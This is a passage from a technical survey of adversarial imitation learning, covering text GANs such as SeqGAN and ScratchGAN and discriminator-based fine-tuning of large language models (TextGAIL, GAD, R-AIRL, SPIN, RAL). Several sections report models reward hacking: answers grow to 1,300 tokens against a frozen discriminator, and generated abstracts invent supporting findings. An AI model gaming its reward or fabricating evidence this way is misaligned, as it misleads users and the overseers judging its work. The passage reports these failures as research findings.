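In the DAIL paper, Chirra and colleagues describe the performance of ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed and say that adversarial variants often match or beat them. They base this on the DRAIL paper and on Jain and colleagues' work. Both papers introduced their own methods and used the older ones as baselines, just as Garg and colleagues had used DAC. A method tends to do worse as someone else's baseline than in its own paper, so the original and later results don't settle which methods perform better.

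These methods can be adapted to demonstrations that lack actions, which weakens another objection from Chirra and colleagues, that the methods are less flexible in cases like this. A version of IQ-Learn trained without the expert's actions scored 3,465 on Hopper with ten demonstrations, close to the expert's 3,533. LS-IQ trains a model to infer the missing actions, and a state-only version of PWIL learned something useful on every robot.

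Advocates of non-adversarial methods can argue that these methods are easier to use. Garg and colleagues say IQ-Learn takes fewer than 15 lines of code on top of an existing algorithm. PWIL's reward has only two hyperparameters. By contrast, when Dadashi and colleagues tried 729 combinations of settings for DAC on Humanoid, only seven averaged above 1,000. But two of the three discriminator learning rates they tried were above the highest rate in the sweep by Orsini and colleagues, where one in ten random configurations scored above 0.51 on Humanoid on the normalized scale. The DAC search therefore shows that users can easily miss the settings that work, but it doesn't show that DAC-like methods fail on Humanoid. PWIL needed tuning too, since Dadashi and colleagues list values for its reinforcement learner alone that allow 192 combinations.

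The experiments by Hussenot and colleagues offer a fairer test because PWIL and the adversarial method had the same tuning budget, although Hussenot also helped develop PWIL. Averaged over nine tasks, PWIL scored about 0.99 and the adversarial method 1.05 when settings were chosen on the task itself, and about 0.62 and 0.56 when settings were borrowed from another task. PWIL's advantage came entirely from the robot tasks, and the adversarial method did better on the hand tasks. A distance that suits running robots may not suit gripping an object, where a discriminator that can learn what matters may be worth the extra tuning.

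## Discriminator rewards in early text generation: SeqGAN to ScratchGAN

An image generator learns directly from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how small changes to each pixel would affect the discriminator's output. A text generator samples each word from a fixed vocabulary, so its output cannot be adjusted in small steps, and the gradient cannot pass back through the sampling step. In 2016 researchers therefore began to use the discriminator's output as a reward, much as GAIL does for robots. Their generators were small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Large language models have since surpassed these generators, but the experiments are still instructive about the history of discriminator rewards.

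In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the generator is the policy. The standard way to train a generator is maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each actual next word given the real words before it. This is behavioural cloning, so errors can compound once the generator continues its own text. Text researchers call this problem exposure bias, and it was their main argument for adversarial training.

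### SeqGAN

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, trained the generator with a policy gradient, which needs only samples and their rewards:

∇J = E[ Σ Q(text so far, word) · ∇ ln p(word | text so far) ]

The sum runs over the words of a sentence, and Q is the expected final reward after choosing each word. Each update makes a word more likely in proportion to its Q, so no update requires the discriminator's gradient.

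SeqGAN's discriminator scores only complete sentences, and its output D is itself the reward. To find Q for a word in the middle of a sentence, SeqGAN has the generator complete the sentence several times and averages the D scores of these completions, called rollouts. If three rollouts from "the cat sat" get D = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, Q for "sat" is 0.6. With ten rollouts per word, a 20-word sentence needs 190 rollouts, since the last word needs none.

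The generator first trains with maximum likelihood until it stops improving. The discriminator then trains on real and generated sentences, and after that the two networks take turns training.

Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial sequences of 20 symbols generated by a recurrent network with random weights, called the oracle. The score measures how improbable a model's sequences are under the oracle, so lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and a model trained by maximum likelihood scored 9.04. In another test, 70 experts judged whether Chinese poems were written by humans. They accepted 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of the maximum likelihood model's and 60% of the real ones.

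### Why training kept failing

SeqGAN depended heavily on pretraining. When Yu and colleagues cut pretraining to 20 epochs (passes through the training data), adversarial training improved the generator slowly and unstably. The discriminator classified the nearly random text as fake with high confidence, so almost every word received the same low reward. When they updated the generator many times for each round of discriminator training, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator didn't improve fast enough to keep up and its rewards became misleading. Training was stable when they updated the discriminator after every generator step.

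The policy gradient is also noisy. Suppose the generator chooses between two words with equal probability, and the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. The gradient for the first word's logit is then 0.3 if the generator samples the first word and -0.2 if it samples the second. The average, 0.05, has the right sign, but the standard deviation is 0.25, five times as large. In a real sentence, the random choice of every other word adds more noise. Subtracting the average reward, 0.5, as a baseline makes both estimates 0.05 in this example. Larger batches also help. Even without the baseline, averaging 512 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.011.

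Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that even careful pretraining did not give the generator stable rewards. Their method, MaliGAN, weights each sentence by D/(1 - D), divided by the sum of these values over the batch. If four sentences have D = 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003, the best one gets half the total weight, although all four look fake to the discriminator. With an ideal discriminator, D/(1 - D) is the density ratio of real to generated text, so weighting by it turns an average over generated text into an average over real text. MaliGAN then has the same expected gradient as maximum likelihood, but estimates it from generated samples.

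*Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) replaces each reward with one based on its rank in the batch. In a batch of 64, the best sentence gets 0.997 and the worst 0.002, however small the original differences were. This prevents vanishing rewards, but the best sentence gets a high reward even if all 64 are bad. The paper's system, LeakGAN, also passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator, so the generator gets guidance before it completes a sentence.

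Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward for every word and added an entropy bonus to keep the text varied. Variety had become a problem because a generator can earn high rewards by repeating a few safe patterns, a failure called mode collapse. They tested for this on image captions using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in one set of texts also occur in another. LeakGAN's captions matched held-out captions better than real captions did (0.63 against 0.56), but covered the held-out captions less well (0.51 against 0.60).

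### Comparing models along a curve

Most early papers reported only the quality of their text, and usually only the best run. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) tried 100 random configurations of each method and retrained the best one seven times. They found no adversarial model convincingly better than maximum likelihood. A simplified SeqGAN that rewarded only complete sentences came closest, with a human rating of 3.49 out of 5 against 3.37 for maximum likelihood, but its text covered real language less well. Adding rollouts lowered the rating to 2.78. The lowest generator learning rate gave the best results on the tuning measure, but it left the pretrained generator almost unchanged.

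Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* how easily a quality score can mislead. They varied the sampling temperature α, which changes a finished generator's word choices without retraining it. The program divides each word's score by α before converting the scores to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/α and rescaling. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes word probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Text becomes safer and more repetitive as α falls, and near 0 the generator always writes the same sentence.

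Here are the scores on SeqGAN's artificial test, where lower is supposed to be better. RankGAN is a variant that ranks sentences instead of classifying them.

| Model | Oracle score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

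Lowering the sampling temperature beat every adversarial method. The best score came from a model that repeats a single sequence, and it is lower, and so better, than the 5.75 that Shi and colleagues report for the oracle's own data. Since a model can outscore the data it is supposed to imitate, the score does not measure imitation.

Caccia and colleagues addressed this by generating text at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. Each model then has a curve instead of a point, which lets readers compare the quality of two models at equal diversity. These scores on news sentences show why one point per model is not enough. Self-BLEU compares generated sentences with each other, so a lower value means more variety.

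| Text | BLEU-5 (quality) | Self-BLEU-5 (repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Maximum likelihood beats LeakGAN on both quality and repetition. Its text is higher quality than SeqGAN's but more repetitive, so ranking those two requires comparing their full curves.

For the main comparison, Caccia and colleagues built an adversarial generator with optional improvements from several earlier papers. They searched 300 configurations of it per data set, but only 50 for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood still gave better quality at every level of diversity they compared, both on BLEU and on measures that use a separate language model. The only method that matched it was cooperative training, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, and it did so only on the artificial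 data.

The variety of the generator's text dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. This explains the earlier successes, since less varied text scores higher when only quality is measured. A higher temperature during training did not help, because the generator adapted to it and produced less varied text afterwards. Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion by approximating the probabilities that adversarial generators assign to text, which were substantially worse than those of the best language models.

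### ScratchGAN

If the best adversarial generators barely moved from their pretrained starting point, perhaps pretraining was holding them back. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, removed it. Their system, ScratchGAN, starts from a random generator and relies on three main changes:

- **A reward for every word.** The discriminator judges each beginning of a sentence, and the reward is 2D - 1, which lies between -1 and 1. A complete random sentence is easy to reject, but a single opening word such as "The" is not, so the generator can learn something before it can write a whole sentence. This also makes rollouts unnecessary.
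- **Large batches.** Each update averages over 512 sentences for news and 768 for Wikipedia text, which reduces the noise in the policy gradient.
- **A regularized discriminator.** Dropout, weight decay and layer normalization (which rescales the activity within each layer) keep the discriminator from memorizing the training text.

ScratchGAN also subtracts a moving average of past rewards as a baseline. Its word representations are partly pretrained, so "from scratch" means only that it skips maximum likelihood pretraining. The discriminator needs each word's position as input, because without it the generator avoided short and long sentences.

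For the ablation, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues started with a SeqGAN-like system that had a reward for every word but no pretraining. They then added large batches, discriminator regularization, pretrained word representations and the baseline, one after another. They measured progress with the Fréchet embedding distance (FED), which converts sentences to vectors and compares the mean and spread of real and generated ones. The distance fell from 0.084 to 0.015, where 0 would be a perfect match. Large batches brought the biggest improvement, and regularization also helped substantially. Because they added the parts in a fixed order, the experiment does not show how much regularization would have helped with small batches. It also does not test the per-word reward, since every version had one.

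ScratchGAN's training was unusually stable for an adversarial text generator. Across 50 random seeds, its Fréchet embedding distance averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run collapsed. Varying the training settings gave 0.021 ± 0.0056. However, those settings stayed within ranges that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe as reasonable, and every run used large batches.

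The best settings were very different from those for robots. On news, the discriminator's learning rate was about 100 times the generator's, whereas Orsini and colleagues' unregularized discriminator had to learn much more slowly than the policy. The discount was 0.23, far lower than on the robots, so a reward three words later counted for about 1% of its full value.

Training against past versions of the generator and discriminator did no better than using the current pair, and making five discriminator updates per generator update did not work. On a small data set, the discriminator quickly overfitted.

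### Did it beat maximum likelihood?

The final comparison was mixed:

| Measure | Better method |
|---|---|
| FED | ScratchGAN, slightly |
| BLEU against Self-BLEU | maximum likelihood |
| Diversity, judged by a language model trained on the samples | maximum likelihood |
| Perplexity on news | maximum likelihood (42 against 154) |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of real text. A value of 42 corresponds to a choice among 42 equally likely words. Maximum likelihood training minimizes perplexity directly, so this measure favours it. FED favours ScratchGAN, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used it to choose ScratchGAN's settings and the best saved version of each run, but chose the maximum likelihood model by perplexity. They conclude that ScratchGAN gives up some local correctness for slightly better overall consistency. One sentence generated by ScratchGAN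 ends "our families are coming from a friend of a family", which is grammatical but makes little sense.

ScratchGAN did not simply copy its training data. Its samples shared fewer sequences of five or more words with that data than either the maximum likelihood model's samples or real held-out sentences did. Some of this difference may reflect awkward phrasing, since fluent news text repeats many stock expressions.

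No single measure could settle the question. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a model that predicts each word from only the previous four. Its sentences were very poor, but it scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, almost the same as real text (20.73). The temperature curve compares two models more fairly, but it is only as reliable as the quality and diversity measures on its axes.

ScratchGAN therefore showed that adversarial training could work without maximum likelihood pretraining, but not that it was the better way to train a text generator. Its dependence on regularization is consistent with the evidence from the harder robot tasks. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes the large batches, per-word rewards and regularization as engineering tricks that the method relies on heavily.

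Later papers claimed clearer wins over maximum likelihood. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) traced instability to how generators sample text during training. They restricted sampling to more probable text and reported results that compared favourably with maximum likelihood on three tasks, including summarization. In *InitialGAN*, Ren and Li (2022) considered word representations like ScratchGAN's a form of pretraining. They initialized every weight randomly and claimed theirs was the first adversarial text generator to beat maximum likelihood without any pretraining.

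## Discriminator rewards for large language models

Unlike ScratchGAN, large language models start from weights that already produce fluent text, and since 2020 researchers have used discriminators to fine-tune such models.

Developers often fine-tune a language model with a fixed reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to write answers that it scores higher. As these answers become less like the ones people compared, the scores become less reliable. The language model may then learn to produce bad answers that score highly, a failure called reward hacking.

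A discriminator that trains alongside the language model needs examples of good answers, but not human comparisons between answers. It also keeps training on the model's newest output. If the model starts earning reward just by writing longer answers, the discriminator soon sees those answers labelled as the model's and lowers their score. As in robotics, the reward function keeps changing, and its signal weakens as the model's answers approach the examples, whereas a preference model can rate an answer above any example.

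Pretraining removes much of SeqGAN's early trouble. The policy's first answers are readable, so the discriminator cannot reject them all as gibberish. The discriminator usually starts from a pretrained model too, so it does not have to learn grammar and meaning from a small data set. Most of the methods below also penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point, which slows the change in the discriminator's training data. But a pretrained discriminator is good at recognizing style, so it can use length and formatting as shortcuts.

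### TextGAIL: pretraining was not enough

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, paired a 117-million-weight GPT-2 generator with a discriminator built on RoBERTa, a pretrained model of similar size. The discriminator scores a human text and a generated text for the same prompt, and converts the difference to a probability, which becomes the generator's reward. If the human text scores 2 and the generated one 0, the reward is 0.12. The generator is trained with PPO, which limits each policy update. At first, 30% of its training examples are human texts with a constant reward, much as in SQIL, and this share falls during training.

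The table shows how removing one part at a time affected results on CommonGEN, where the model writes a sentence from a few given words. Lower perplexity and higher BLEU are better.

| Version | Perplexity | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TextGAIL | 14.9 | 16.2 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.9 | 15.1 |
| Discriminator that judges one text at a time | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| No PPO | 111 | diverged |
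| No human texts in the generator's training | 133 | not given |
| SeqGAN with pretrained networks | 140 | diverged |

Using pretrained networks was therefore not enough to stabilize SeqGAN's method. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 15.7 on BLEU-2, and TextGAIL beat that only when its discriminator was pretrained. Pretraining also changed what the discriminator learned. The pretrained discriminator picked the sensible ending of a story 79% of the time, compared with 51% without pretraining, although it had not trained on that task.

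Human raters preferred TextGAIL to ordinary fine-tuning on CommonGEN (60% to 35%) and on story endings (61% to 23%). Their preferences did not differ significantly on image captions and news, two tasks in which the model writes without a prompt. Wu and colleagues also trained a new classifier to recognize each model's output. It identified the fine-tuned model's text with 94% accuracy and TextGAIL's with 77%.

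### Distilling a teacher from its text alone

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developers usually get its text but not its token probabilities. The standard method is then supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which is behavioural cloning. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a discriminator and called the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

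The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra output that gives a complete answer a score s. For a teacher's answer T and a student's answer S to the same prompt, its loss is

-ln sigmoid(s(T) - s(S))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's score is higher by 2. TextGAIL's discriminator has the same loss, but GAD uses the score s(S) directly as the student's reward. For an ideal discriminator, that score is the log of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities of giving the answer, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GAD's reward is therefore AIRL's logit applied to whole answers.

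The constant has no effect because GAD trains the student with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, eight in GAD's case, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This also keeps small rewards from vanishing. For example, four rewards of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 become -0.58, -0.58, -0.58 and 1.73, just as rewards a hundred times larger would.

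Training has two stages:

1. **Warm-up, one epoch.** The student learns from the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart.
2. **Adversarial training, two epochs.** For each batch of 256 prompts, the program samples answers, updates the student on their rewards and then updates the discriminator.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the training data were its answers to 200,000 prompts from chatbot users. The five students had between 3 and 14 billion weights. GPT-4o graded the students by writing its own answer to each prompt and scoring the student's against it. The table shows the results on 500 held-out prompts from the same source. On these prompts, the teacher scored 51.7 and its answers averaged 329 tokens (words or parts of words).

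| Student | Score before | Score, fine-tuning | Score, GAD | Tokens, fine-tuning | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD also did better than fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts. Averaged over those sets, GAD raised the students' scores by 1.5 to 2.3 points, while fine-tuning changed them by -0.4 to 0.8 points.

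Length makes these gains harder to interpret. GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while the fine-tuned students' answers were closer to the teacher's in length. The grading prompt listed level of detail among the factors for GPT-4o to consider. The two Llama students had both the smallest increases in length compared with fine-tuning and the smallest gains in score. The 14B student scored higher than its teacher. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which saved version of each model to evaluate, keeping the highest-scoring one whose length was acceptable.

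Human judges provide some independent support. In almost every comparison with three of the students, they preferred GAD more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. They may also favour longer answers, and a comparison at equal length would help settle this.

### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

To test the effect of updating the discriminator, Chi and colleagues trained one on a fixed student's answers for two epochs, then froze it and used it as the reward for a new student. After about 300 updates, the new student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This did not happen with GAD, which keeps updating its discriminator. Continued updates therefore prevented extreme length hacking, although the moderate increase in length remained.

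The 7B model scored 50.8 with both networks warmed up, 49.7 without the student's warm-up, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly below fine-tuning alone. Xu and colleagues likewise pretrain both the policy and the reward for control tasks. Zhu and Wang point out that GAD's warm-up also brings the student close to its teacher, whereas their robot policy started from different demonstrations. If the discriminator can easily tell the learner's outputs from the examples it imitates at the start, that may therefore mean different things in the two systems.

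Replacing the paired loss with ordinary classification of single answers lowered the 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. Chi and colleagues tried a larger discriminator with two students, and it helped neither. These differences are small and rely on scores from the same automatic grader.

Training the 14B student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning uses less compute per update because it needs no sampled answers and no second model. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a competing, partly on-policy distillation method, also lists the warm-up stage among GAD's requirements.

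### Rewards for steps of reasoning

GAD gives one score to a whole answer, which does not show where an argument went wrong. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a discriminator that scores individual tokens of a reasoning trace. Their method, R-AIRL, computes each token's reward with AIRL's formula.

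D means something different in R-AIRL than in GAIL. R-AIRL labels expert traces as positive, along with policy traces that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are policy traces that reach a different answer and expert traces with deliberate errors, such as a changed number. Both classes contain text in both styles, so the discriminator cannot separate them by recognizing the writer.

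R-AIRL compares the final answer with the expert's, which is essentially what a verifier does for arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. It is therefore closer to training on correct answers than one would expect from its name, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as needing no external verifier.

In separate experiments, the discriminator scored only the last token, every 15th token, or every token. In each case, the program averages the rewards over the trace, and GRPO gives every token in it the same credit. If a trace contains two good steps and one bad one, the policy update treats all three alike. Scoring every token changes what the discriminator learns and helps locate errors, but it does not give the policy separate feedback on each step.

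The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU-Pro contains questions from many academic subjects, and MedReason contains medical questions. The last column gives the results of training directly on whether the answer is correct.

| Task | Policy | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, every token | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
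| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
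| MedReason | Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

These results do not depend on a language model grader. Scoring only the last token beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, though the gains outside GSM8K were at most 1.7 points. The correctness reward won in all nine. The comparison omits the policies' scores before training, so the large gains on GSM8K could partly reflect harm from fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

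The token scores are more useful for finding errors. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct trace, the largest drop in reward fell within one token of it in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The rewards can also be used to select answers. On GSM8K, using them to pick one of 16 answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no learned reward, raised it by 16 points.

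### Three stabilizers and their counterparts on robots

R-AIRL first trains the discriminator alone for 250 updates. It then uses three measures, each similar to a practice in robot control, to keep adversarial training stable.

The first is a pair of buffers that hold positive and negative traces from the 50 most recent batches. DAC also trains its discriminator on old data, but its policy learns from the buffer as well. R-AIRL's policy learns only from new traces, so the buffers stabilize the discriminator but don't reduce the number of traces the policy must generate. Old data should also distort the reward less than in DAC, because a trace with a wrong answer remains wrong whichever policy generated it, while an action that was common under an old policy may be rare under the current one.

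R-AIRL makes three discriminator updates per policy update so that the discriminator keeps up with the policy. On robots, too many updates can make the discriminator too strong, but R-AIRL's discriminator separates right from wrong answers, so in principle a perfect one would be the best reward available.

Finally, the program clips each token's reward to a fixed range. LS-IQ also limits its rewards, to protect its critic. There is less need for clipping in GRPO, which has no critic and already rescales the rewards. Like label smoothing, clipping limits the reward's size but not its slope.

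Of these three measures, Fanconi and colleagues varied only the clipping, keeping the buffers and the number of discriminator updates fixed. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 52% to 58% across six settings with no clear trend, and the version without clipping reached 58%. They call clipping a secondary choice.

The labels mattered far more. The check for matching answers raised a 3B policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 31% to 56% and the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the deliberate errors raised that correlation to 0.54 and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but hardly changed the policy's accuracy.

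### SPIN: playing against an earlier copy

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, remove the separate discriminator. Their method, SPIN, derives the score from two versions of the same language model:

s(answer) = λ ln(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions give the answer, and λ sets how cautiously the model changes. The old version answers all the prompts, and the new version then trains on those answers and the reference answers, with the same paired loss as GAD. With λ = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 if the new version doubles the probability of the reference answer and halves that of the old version's answer. The new version then becomes the opponent for the next round.

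As in IQ-Learn, one function determines both the policy and the reward. SPIN needs no reinforcement learning, and the opponent stays fixed within each round. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal round changes the model's distribution to one proportional to

p_old · (p_data / p_old)^(1/λ),

where p_data is the distribution of the reference answers. Suppose the references choose answer A 90% of the time and the model chooses it 50% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 75%, 84% and then 87%, without overshooting. This assumes that the model can represent each ideal distribution and that training finds it.

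SPIN was applied to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the reference data, using 50,000 of the same prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average on six fixed-answer benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths rose from 58.1 to 63.2, while further supervised fine-tuning brought little or no gain. Its score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, rose from 5.9 to 6.8.

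Training longer in the first round did not help as much as starting a second. This supports updating the opponent, much as GAD's frozen-discriminator test supports updating the reward. The gains shrank with each round, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reference data limit how far the model can improve. They describe those data as human, but the conversations come from OpenAI's models, so the experiment is also a form of distillation. SPIN does not need a second trainable network, but it cannot use a discriminator larger than the policy.

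### A learned judge as the only reward

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) tests whether a discriminator can replace a verifier altogether. Its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), trains a separate language model as the discriminator, which receives only the final answer, not the reasoning. The policy's reward is D, the discriminator's probability that the answer is a reference. RAL needs neither expert reasoning nor a check for matching answers.

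RAL uses a gate to skip the judge's update when the judge's recent accuracy is too high, with a limit on how many updates it can skip in a row. R-AIRL does the opposite and adds extra updates. Skipping updates makes sense for RAL because its judge separates references from generated answers, so it can become too strong, as GAIL's discriminator can.

Bou and colleagues used three tasks with exact checkers, which they withheld from RAL. The policy had to multiply four-digit numbers, write code containing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, or work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The scores are the fraction of test problems solved:

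| Training | Multiplication | Arithmetic in code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Exact checker as reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

RAL matched the exact checker on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, but it trained for longer than the baselines. On the third task, plain fine-tuning beat both. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge helped there because it can rank several wrong answers, while a checker gives them all zero. The tasks suit a discriminator unusually well because numbers and formulas vary little in style. In multiplication, each problem has one correct answer, so a wrong product differs from the reference only in its value.

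Larger judges consistently gave better rewards, whereas GAD gained nothing from a larger discriminator. GAD's answers were long and open-ended, so the extra capacity may have gone into recognizing style. But Chi and colleagues tried only one larger discriminator per student and had no accuracy gate, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Related methods vary the discriminator's role, inputs or training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator reward with a verifier, so the discriminator shapes how an answer reads while the verifier checks whether it is correct. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the policy and the discriminator both learn to reason before they respond. Bou and colleagues note that this method remains less accurate than training with a verifier. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives the discriminator only features the user has chosen,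 which can exclude known shortcuts but also anything the user forgot to include. *GLARE* (2026) trains its discriminator to rank a real continuation of a meeting above several generated by the current model.

Bou and colleagues also tested RAL on text that no program can check. They trained a policy to write biomedical abstracts without telling it the field. With a frozen commercial model as judge, the reward kept rising while 125 of 128 abstracts converged on microplastics in Pacific oysters. With RAL's co-trained judge, the policy learned to write about biomedical topics and its abstracts stayed varied. The two judges were different models with different reward formats, so this comparison is less clean than GAD's, but it supports the same conclusion.

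In the hardest test, the policy wrote a grant abstract given only the title. The judge had 235 billion weights and the policy 32 billion, though only the policy is needed after training. The judge also trained on replayed answers, and a slowly updated copy of it computed the rewards, similar to using a target network to stabilize a critic. Five language models, each shown a real and a generated abstract, mistook the real one for the generated one 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% for every alternative. Biomedical researchers did so 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. Their rate was 44% before training, and the final figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the human evidence for an improvement is weaker than the automatic evidence.

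Performance still rose and fell during training, which Bou and colleagues list as a limitation. The later abstracts also cited preliminary findings to support their hypotheses. The policy must have invented these findings, because it was given only a title. Real abstracts often report such findings, and a judge that reads only the title and abstract cannot check whether they are true.
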